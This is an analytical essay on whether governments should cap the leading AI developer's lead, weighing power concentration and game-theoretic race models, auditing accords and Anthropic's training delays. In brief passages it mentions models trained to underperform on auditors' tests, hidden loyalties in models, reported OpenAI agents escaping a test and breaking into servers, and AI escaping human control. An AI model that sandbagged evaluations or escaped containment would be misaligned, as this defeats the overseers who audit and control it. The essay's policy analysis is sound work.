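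A much smaller lead can create lesser kinds of dependence. When Anthropic gave a few large technology companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, it decided who could repair their software first. That may have been a sensible choice, and the companies' users benefited. But other firms had to rely on Anthropic's judgment about something important to them, and for this to happen, Anthropic only needed to have a better tool than theirs for a few months.

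Domination of a whole society is therefore not a pressing concern at today's leads and pace. It would become one if a developer fully automated its research a few months before anyone else and kept the results in-house. Governments could also create the problem by merging the frontier developers into a single national project, which Forethought thinks could produce a lead of many years.

### What would reduce the power?

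Anderson holds that a remedy should fit the injustice, and that private satisfactions can't make up for public oppression. A company that could treat people however it liked wouldn't correct this injustice by paying them all. By the same reasoning, a cap on capability is an odd response to unchecked power, because it makes the company's models weaker without giving anyone a say in how the company uses them.

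If the government holds the leader at 174 until the follower gets there too, two companies will have the power that one had before. They may restrain each other, or they may both work for the same president. Inside each company, the chief executive will still decide who can use the best model and for what. A cap on the leader does nothing about this concentration within companies, which worries Forethought as much as concentration between them.

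Most of Forethought's own proposals would divide control over AI capabilities without limiting the capabilities themselves. Auditors with full access to training data would inspect models for hidden loyalties. Legislators from all the major parties would learn what developers' strongest internal models can do. No single person could command enough military robots to stage a coup. Armies would buy AI from several developers, so that the company whose systems fly the drones isn't the only one able to check them.

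Wider access is part of the plan too, but how wide depends on the capability:

| Capability | Who should have access, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Strategy and general office work | The public where possible, otherwise a range of trusted groups, including employees, auditors and all political parties |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then others |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
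| Military research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |

This answers much of the worry about misuse, because preventing one executive from having sole control of a weapons model doesn't require publishing it. It is also narrower than the position of the 32 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, that signed a letter this summer opposing restrictions on open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone access, including the people the table is meant to keep out.

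An outside overseer may seize the power it is meant to check. Forethought names heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, so a rule that simply put the leading developer under the president's control could make matters worse. Oversight also has to be divided between the executive, the legislature, the courts, independent auditors and, ideally, allied governments.

These safeguards are far from secure. A leader determined to seize power would try to remove them, and a company could train its models to do badly on an auditor's tests. Forethought replies that many people would take power only if they had an easy opportunity, and that some safeguards, such as the terms of a government contract, can't be changed by one party alone. This gives reasonable hope if auditors can still understand the company's models, but much less if those models are three years ahead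 of anything the auditors have.

In that case, the concern about domination does support an unusual kind of limit on capability. A government could forbid a developer to let its internal models run more than a set distance ahead of the best models available to its auditors. The developer could comply by slowing down or by giving the auditors its newest model, and if it always shared the model, it would never have to slow down. A plain cap makes sense mainly as a stopgap, if full automation of AI research arrives before the auditors are in place. The cap should end when the auditors can do their job, even if the follower is still 14 points behind.

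## Does a smaller lead make the race safer or more dangerous?

A government that isn't worried about the leading developer's power might still want to hold it back because it thinks a closer race is safer. This instrumental case for narrowing the lead depends on how companies would respond. A company that is far behind may skip safety tests to catch up, so a smaller gap could make it more patient. But a leader may skip the same tests because a rival is close behind, and then a smaller gap would make the race more dangerous.

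There is little direct evidence, because developers have raced towards advanced AI only once and that race isn't over. Most research therefore uses game theory. Researchers specify what each competitor can do and what it wants, then look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice. They reach different conclusions about the effect of a smaller lead, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

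### Why a close rival might make the leader careless

In the oldest well-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winning team's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

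A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team could draw level by taking Δ less precaution than the leader, and its AI would then succeed with probability *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It is indifferent between the two when

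*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*

If the leader is any more careful than this, the second team will gain by overtaking. So the leader's safety is proportional to its lead, until the lead is large enough to make it completely safe. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. A cap that cut the lead to 0.2 would raise the chance to 80 percent, and in an exact tie disaster would be certain.

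These percentages are not forecasts, because no one knows how to measure real leads on this scale, where a lead of 1 means that the second team couldn't get ahead of a perfectly careful leader even by dropping every precaution. But the direction of the effect is clear, and it is the same whether the gap narrows because the leader falls back or because the follower improves. Reducing enmity, by contrast, makes the race safer, since a lead of 0.2 allows complete safety if *e* is also 0.2.

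Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

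When capabilities are public, extra teams add danger because they make a close race more likely. The best team's average lead over the second-best falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, extra teams add danger because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so has less to lose by making its own victory riskier. However, adding teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and precautions slow them only a little compared with the differences in capability, because the weak teams that take risks are then unlikely to win.

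A stranger result is that teams are safest when they have no information, which seems to count against putting outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, as Amodei wants.

But each team in the model chooses its level of safety once, and the race ends when one of them wins. A leader can't slow down, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. The model leaves out this kind of restraint, which companies were discussing in 2026.

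### A race in which the leader can wait

Twelve days after Amodei called for pacing, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than racing.

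As long as the leader is at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Above it, there is a hazard of a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good, and the hazard may grow with the leader's distance above the threshold. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's:

profit = exp(*a* × own capability − *b* × rival's capability)

Here *a* is larger than *b*, so if both firms improve equally, both earn more.

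Fudenberg and Koh ask when the firms can sustain what they call the pacing profile. It works like this:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- The leader may race to some distance above the threshold. It then stops until either the threshold or its rival has caught up. A leader exactly at the threshold can move along with it at speed *g*.
- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along it together. If they are slightly above it, they both pause. If they are far above it they race, because waiting would cost them too much.

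A plan to prevent catastrophe can let the follower race, because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm. If the leader has stopped at 174 and the follower climbs from 160 to 170, the best model in the world is still at 174, so the hazard is no higher than before.

This is a strong assumption, since it means that two companies with the same dangerous model create no more risk than one. That is reasonable if the danger is a flaw that all models at that level share and nobody yet knows how to fix. It is much less reasonable for theft or misuse, since each additional company with the model adds another chance of either. A follower with poor safety practices might also cause a disaster with a model that the leader could have handled safely.

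### When pacing is worth more than racing

The simplest case has two firms that are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. Suppose the hazard is some constant *h* whenever they are above it. Let *r* be the discount rate, which measures how much less a firm values profit the later it arrives. As multiples of current yearly profit, the two options are worth

pacing together = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*))

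racing together = 1 / (*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*)

Take *a* − *b* = 0.2, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3, with time in years. These numbers are only for illustration.

| Hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 4 |

Firms' profits grow at 20 percent a year if they race and 10 percent if they pace. Racing is therefore worth more to the firms as long as the hazard is below 0.10, the difference between the two growth rates. In general, joint pacing is worth more to them than joint racing when the hazard *h* is greater than (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

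At a hazard of 0.05, the chance of disaster within ten years of racing is 39 percent, and the firms, which count only their own lost profits, would still rather race. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of the harm to other people. So even if racing is worth more to two companies, that doesn't mean it is better for anyone else.

Faster safety progress also favours pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoff falls from 0.10 to 0.04. Even at a hazard of 0.05, pacing is then worth 7.1 and racing 6.7. A government could speed up safety progress by funding safety research, without changing who is ahead.

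### What each firm would do on its own

The comparison so far shows which option two level firms would pick if they could choose together. But each firm chooses its own speed, so the equilibrium conditions are different and depend on *a* and *b* separately. Suppose *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.2.

Permanent pacing isn't an equilibrium when the hazard is below 0.10, because either firm would gain by racing. Racing stops being an equilibrium when the hazard is above 0.20, which is (1 − *g*)*a*, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these cutoffs, both are equilibria. At 0.15, for example, both firms would be better off if both paced, but if each expects the other to race regardless, they will race.

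The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth without getting the benefit of a slower rival.

The size of the lead matters in this middle range. Suppose the hazard is 0.15, the leader is at the threshold and the follower is some distance behind. While the leader paces and the follower races, the leader's profit stands still, since its own progress adds 20 percent a year and the follower's takes 20 percent away. After the follower catches up, both firms pace and profit grows at 10 percent a year without risk. If the leader races instead, its profit grows at 20 percent a year, but with a hazard of 0.15. The leader will therefore put up with some flat years for the sake of safe growth later, but not with too many of them. Fudenberg and Koh's payoffs give these values, again as multiples of the leader's current yearly profit:

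| Lead, in months of full-speed work | Time the follower needs to catch up | Leader's value from pacing | Leader's value from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 1 year | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 2 years | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 24 | 4 years | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The leader is willing to stop racing if its lead is less than about 18 months. With a two-year lead it keeps racing, but anything that cut the lead to less than 18 months could make it willing to stop. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a leader becomes more careful as its lead grows.

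It is probably the best available argument that closer races are safer, but it applies only when the hazard is between 0.10 and 0.20. Below that range, narrowing the lead won't get the firms to pace permanently, and above it, a leader at the threshold will pace however far ahead it is. Within the range, the leader slows down only if it expects the follower to do the same after catching up.

### What if the companies can't see each other's best models?

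The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see exactly how capable the other is. To study the effect of unreleased models, Fudenberg and Koh suppose instead that a new capability becomes visible, and starts to earn profits and create risk, only after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can then race unseen for the length of the delay, and by the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead it can keep.

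If the hazard is too low for pacing when everything is visible, pacing is impossible with any delay, and if it is above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay. Between those two levels, an agreement can survive a delay only up to some maximum length. With the numbers used above, that maximum is about three years at a hazard of 0.15 but only about six months at 0.11, where the firms barely prefer pacing in the first place.

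These figures probably understate the risk of secrecy, because unreleased models can also be dangerous. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers had escaped from a test.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to embedded evaluators. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more information made the race riskier, but the teams in their model could only use it to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that can respond to each other can use the same information to enforce an agreement. Without an agreement to enforce, evaluators who report how close the companies are might well do more harm than good.

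### When the follower is the one who gambles

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower can't cause a disaster until it catches up with the leader. Other researchers think followers are a large part of the danger.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied two states that must decide whether to use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower uses the technology only if it catches up, so narrowing the gap is dangerous. But if the states are very hostile and the follower is fairly close to the leader's level, the follower will cut corners on safety in the hope of gaining an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

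Between two hostile states, closing only part of the gap may be worse than leaving it alone. A follower with no chance of winning has little reason to gamble, but one that is almost level may be able to gamble without being able to win safely. A cap on the leader that narrows the gap without closing it could leave the follower in that position.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety improvements can backfire. If rivals are holding back their riskiest technologies, making those technologies somewhat safer may persuade the rivals to use them. This complicates the case for funding safety research instead of narrowing the lead, though small improvements are more of a worry than large ones.

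An experiment with human players gives some support to the idea that developers who are behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. This is better evidence about behaviour than an equilibrium calculation, but the players, unlike AI developers, had no safety department, board or government watching them.

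*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents another model, in which the leader can offer to share other discoveries if the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards of being first are high, this deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. If that is right, a government that wants such a deal may have a reason to narrow a wide lead but also a reason not to eliminate it.

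### Four outcomes for two countries

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) combine the leader's temptations with the follower's in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They work mostly at KU Leuven and at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. In their model, two countries each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. A country that pauses is less likely to get there first, but it still could.

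A country that wins safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If a racing country wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, in which case both countries lose *C*. *C* can be greater than 1 because a catastrophe may be far worse than victory is good. The result also depends on the capability gap and on how uncertain it is that anyone can build the technology.

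The authors identify four outcomes:

- **Safe Harmony:** both countries pause.
- **Preemption:** both race.
- **Trust:** each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the follower races.

In their formulas, the cost of catastrophe that would persuade a country to pause rises with its chance of losing the race if both sides behaved alike. A smaller gap therefore makes the follower easier to persuade and the leader harder. With the winner's advantage at its maximum and little technological uncertainty, which is one of the cases that Roussel and colleagues plot, the formulas give these outcomes:

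| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Leader's chance of winning 50% (a tie) | 73% | 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Preemption | Subversion |
| 3 | Trust | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Narrowing the gap has no benefit at the top of the table. At a cost of 5, a tie is worse than a gap, because two countries that would both have paused with a gap between them have to trust each other when they are tied.

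At a cost of 3, narrowing the gap from 88 percent to a tie could raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe. In Subversion, the racing follower wins 38 percent of the time, so the chance of a catastrophe is 5.7 percent. In a tie, the chance is zero if both countries pause and 15 percent if both race. Narrowing the gap therefore reduces the risk only if the countries have more than a 62 percent chance of pausing together.

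At a cost of 2, closing the gap partway makes the outcome worse by turning Subversion into Preemption, but closing it completely improves the outcome by giving the countries a chance to pause.

A columnist in The New Indian Express called Amodei's essay "a Subversion document" because it would have the leader slow down while export controls hold back a follower that may not slow down. The columnist argued that Subversion ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. That fits the formulas, but a wider gap does make Subversion less dangerous. If the leader's chance of winning an even contest rises from 88 to 98 percent, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 5.7 to 1.1 percent, because the reckless follower is less likely to win.

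Reducing the winner's advantage, *W*, is a more reliable way to help. When the two countries are tied, cutting *W* from 1 to 0.7 halves the cost at which both could agree to pause, from 1.6 to 0.8. The countries could reduce *W* by promising to share the technology's benefits, whoever builds it.

Like Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues let each side choose only once and assume the race stops when somebody wins. They expect a longer game would change the results, because a country might pause to work on safety until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead.

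### Does it matter how many competitors there are?

A cap on the leader can also change how many developers have a serious chance of winning. If one company is far ahead and the next two are level with each other, holding back the first might create a three-way race.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms makes the race more dangerous, because more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work.

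They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm, but firms keep racing anyway. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win. This might be why some executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology they warn about.

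Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but the effect on safety reverses at the same critical number of firms. With few firms, more resources can make the result safer because each firm can do more safety work. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with only a handful of developers. It would slow them down, but it might also lead them to cut safety research.

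Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In this model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but if anyone goes past an unknown limit, everybody suffers a catastrophe. Two competitors are more reckless than one, but adding more makes them less reckless, at least when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe.

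This is because cutting corners gains a player less when it has more rivals. If a player's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, being 1 percent stronger than otherwise equal rivals raises that chance by 0.25 percentage points against one rival but only 0.16 against four. The catastrophe would be just as bad for the player in either case. And because only the most reckless player determines the risk, extra players who behave like everyone else add no risk.

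In both models, risk rises when the number of serious competitors goes from one to two, but the models differ on what happens when it goes from two to five. The 2026 model seems closer to the AI industry, where safety work uses researchers and chips that could otherwise go to building better AI systems. But the earlier model is also partly realistic, since a company with many competitors may doubt that skipping one test will make it the winner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that adding developers makes each one race harder, but that they slow down if they all publish their discoveries immediately and nobody can get ahead.

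### Which assumptions decide whether narrowing helps?

Whether a smaller lead makes the race safer depends largely on whether competitors can respond to each other. If each must commit without knowing what the others will do, a close rival is mainly a reason to hurry. But if they can watch each other and change speed, a follower that has caught up can join the leader in slowing down. American companies with evaluators in their offices are closer to the second situation than hostile governments are, so narrowing the lead would probably be safest among them. But it is probably also least needed there, because the leading American companies are only a few months apart, which in the worked example is already close enough for a leader to wait.

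The effect of a smaller lead also depends on who would cause the disaster. If the danger comes only from the most capable model, the follower can catch up without adding to the danger. If the follower might take risks with a weaker model, the effect depends on how hostile the follower is and how much of the gap remains.

If the government lifts the cap as soon as the follower catches up, the race restarts from a tie. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman consider this the most dangerous starting point, while Fudenberg and Koh consider it a good one only if the hazard is high enough and each firm expects the other to pace. Anyone who wants a cap to make the race closer should therefore have an agreement ready for when the cap ends.

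A cap also holds back the most capable model in the world, which may reduce the risk regardless of who is ahead. If a smaller lead itself makes a race safer, giving the follower a copy of the leader's best model should work about as well as a cap, without limiting anyone's capabilities. Many supporters of a cap would strongly object to this. They may be right, but then they want the cap mostly to keep anyone from having a more dangerous model.

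## What changes when one developer's restraint lowers the risk to everyone?

A cap that keeps anyone from having a more dangerous model protects people in every country, including those where the leader's rivals work. When the cap only lowered the leader's people from 10 to 8, it helped nobody and was a case of leveling down. But if it also halves a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe, as in the prioritarian example, the other two groups gain. The leader's people are then sacrificing for other people's safety, so the leveling-down objection fails.

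The people who lose something under the cap may also benefit overall. If they lost half a point of well-being from the cap instead of two, their expected well-being would rise slightly, from 9 to 9.03, because they would also be safer.

When a leader's restraint lowers the risk to everyone, the leader can't choose who benefits. A rival that keeps racing gets the same extra safety as one that slows down. Each developer would therefore prefer that another developer show restraint.

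The cap also narrows the lead, but that is not part of its justification. If the follower's models were the dangerous ones, perhaps because it had skipped its safety tests, the same reasoning would support capping the follower, even though that would widen the lead.

### People who never accepted the risk

The part of a developer's risk that falls on others is a risk externality. If a catastrophe would affect everyone equally, about 96 percent of the people who bear an American developer's risk live outside the United States, and nobody asked them whether they accept it.

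*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who read the warning could choose not to buy shares, but a farmer in Kenya can't opt out of the risk.

People often impose risks on strangers without asking permission, as drivers do to pedestrians. But most people travel by road and benefit from it, so the risks are roughly mutual, and drivers need a licence and insurance. By contrast, only a handful of companies create the risk of frontier AI, and no insurer could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe.

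A company could reply that the farmer also stands to gain from better medicine, and might well accept the gamble if someone explained it. Bostrom's argument about people with few years left makes this a serious reply. But the company would be guessing what other people would agree to, and it profits from one answer. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was giving only his own views, thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that the company met clear standards.

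### Three developers and a shared danger

The economist Li Gan tries to estimate how much faster developers go when each ignores part of the risk it creates. Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering behind AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three equal developers decides what share of its compute to use for making its AI more capable. Each uses another 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

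Slowing down lets safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability, which lowers the hazard at every later level. But it also exposes the world for longer to models that are already dangerous. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard *H*, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75 percent chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.39.

A catastrophe at any of the three developers wipes out the future value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, one developer wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as the rest of its business. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

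Let *V* be the cumulative hazard that disappears if all three developers take one month longer. Gan's argument then goes like this:

1. If only one developer takes the extra month, the hazard falls by a third of *V*. All three companies are safer, but the one that waited counts only the benefit to itself.
2. Waiting costs that developer 0.25 percent of its expected value because profits come later, and another 2.5 percent because its odds of winning the prize get worse.
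3. So it waits only if a third of *V* is at least 2.75 percent, which means that *V* must be at least 8.3 percent.
4. If a common rule makes all three wait, the hazard falls by the whole of *V*, and nobody's odds change. The extra month is worthwhile for them if *V* is at least 0.25 percent.

In general, with *N* developers, the two conditions are

one developer waits if *V* ≥ *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

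all wait under a common rule if *V* ≥ *r*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start helps, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. A racing developer will accept a month of delay only if it removes at least 33 times as much hazard as would justify a common rule.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
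|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The prize and the risk externality both make racing riskier than a common rule. Because they multiply each other, the share of the gap in risk attributed to each depends on which is removed first. Removing the prize first closes about 91 percent of the gap, which leaves only about 9 percent for the externality. If each developer first had to count all the hazard that its own research adds, while still competing for the prize, the chance of a catastrophe would fall to 33 percent, and removing the prize would then close only 39 percent of the original gap.

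Gan sets the common rule in the model at the speed that maximizes the three companies' joint value, leaving out the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone else. The companies would therefore take 69 months for their own sake if they could bind each other to a common speed. Counting other people's lives would be a reason to go even more slowly, and counting the patients waiting for cures would be a reason to go faster.

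### What one developer can achieve alone

Gan also works out what happens if one developer slows down and the other two choose whatever speed suits them best:

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one developer slows | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A developer that almost stops its research cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent. This is only 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve, but 18 percentage points is a large benefit from one company. Most of it comes from the company adding less danger itself, since the risk would still fall to about 61 percent if its rivals didn't slow down at all.

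Gan's formulas also give the value of each company's prospects, which makes it possible to say who pays. If we set that value at 100 when all three race, the results are roughly these:

| | One developer | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 100 | 100 |
| It slows and the others race | 80 | 210 |
| All three slow | 330 | 330 |
| It races and the others stay slow | 470 | 110 |

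If one developer slows down alone, it loses about a fifth of its value because its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in a hundred. Its rivals' value more than doubles because they are both safer and more likely to win. All three developers are much better off if everyone slows down, but each could then gain by racing, so Gan concludes that they wouldn't keep a voluntary pledge.

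This result assumes that each developer's research adds its own danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes only from the most capable AI system, so if three developers were tied, one could stop without making anyone safer. A leader's restraint would still help, but only until a rival caught up.

### Publishing everything and auditing everything

In Gan's model, the race slows either under a common rule or when every developer immediately publishes its discoveries about capabilities. With publication, all three developers work from the same knowledge, so none can get ahead and the contest for the prize disappears. A developer that does more research also brings forward every other developer's arrival, along with the danger. It therefore weighs the whole hazard against its own small gain from finishing earlier, as it would under a common rule, and the developers slow to the same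 pace.

This is probably the most favourable result for anyone who wants to reduce risk by eliminating leads, but it depends on developers publishing all their research immediately. If a developer publishes late or keeps some research private, part of the race returns. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read what the developers publish, and treats the danger as models escaping human control. If the danger is that someone will build a biological weapon, publishing everything could make it much worse.

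The US government has chosen audits. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

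According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments concerns how fast they develop AI.

Gan therefore finds that each developer would gain as much as before from being early, so the Accord wouldn't slow the race. It could still make the race less dangerous. If it led every developer to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, even though the developers would use some of the extra safety to go faster. That is slightly lower than the risk if one developer nearly stopped its research. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent. But the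 Accord doesn't require any developer to devote five times as much compute to safety.

### How much depends on the inputs

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their compute on research. The model therefore estimates how differently the developers would behave under a common rule if those figures were right, but provides no evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

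If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule would reduce it to about 4 percent. To persuade a racing developer, a month of delay would then have to remove about seven times as much hazard as it would to justify the rule, instead of 33 times as much. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent, but Gan's method fails below about 12 percent because the developers would spend more than half their compute on research even with no prize to win.

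The case for delay also depends on safety researchers learning something useful over time. If they learned nothing, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. The developers in Gan's model each choose one speed and keep to it, so they can't punish a rival for racing or reward it for slowing.

The 69-month figure therefore deserves little weight. We can be much more confident in the reason for the difference: a company that bears only part of a risk will take more of it than the people who share it would choose.

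### When restraint helps others and when it backfires

Rivals might respond to one developer's restraint by slowing down, carrying on or speeding up. Gan finds that restraint has two opposing effects on rivals near a tie. A rival whose odds of winning have just improved has more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives it a reason to slow down. But each extra month of progress now also raises its odds by more, which gives it a reason to hurry. With *N* developers, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the rest of each company. This is always true with two developers. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times the rest of the company, and with five, more than 15 times. So a small act of restraint is more likely to spread when there are few competitors.

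Gan unrealistically assumes that developers learn nothing from each other. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't learn from American models. When the leader slows down, followers who depend on it soon have less to copy. A close American rival with its own methods and enough compute would probably be affected less.

Restraint also has to produce some safety benefit. Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a developer uses its head start for safety work without falling behind, and points out that the time this provides is limited to the length of the lead. A developer that drops out of the race, by contrast, accepts that others will overtake it. Those others still pose the original danger, although the developer that dropped out can put more of its staff and chips into safety research that everyone can use.

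The usual objection to dropping out is that the careful company would lose its influence. To illustrate this influence, Amodei says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works better for the leading company, but admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

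Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices, and could still influence them from second place. Amodei agrees that a company can influence others to some extent from behind, so they disagree partly about how much influence it would lose, which nobody has measured. The possible loss of influence is a fairly good reason for a company not to drop out of the race, but a poor reason not to use up its lead by waiting, because after a few weeks' pause it will still have customers and applicants.

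### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. In October Amodei wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The companies with early access could use the time to fix their software, but the delay didn't limit how capable Anthropic's next model could become.

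A more recent delay does limit capability. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls the delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the finished model is also six weeks late, the delay will cut Anthropic's November lead over OpenAI by between a third and just over half.

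Anthropic seems to be using the delay for safety work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than a hundred others. Small-scale research on new models continues. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

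Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait. For two weeks after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its staff may use the model for safety and security work but not for research to make later models more capable. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. It probably slows progress very little, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model made them 10 percent faster, going without it for 14 days would set them back less than a day and a half. More importantly, the wait gives people two weeks to study the model before researchers use it to build its successor.

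Tech Trenches doubts that anyone outside Anthropic can check these claims. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the training run begin. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research during the 14 days, and it hasn't said that anyone will inspect the records. Meanwhile, it released its new products shortly before it sold shares to the public.

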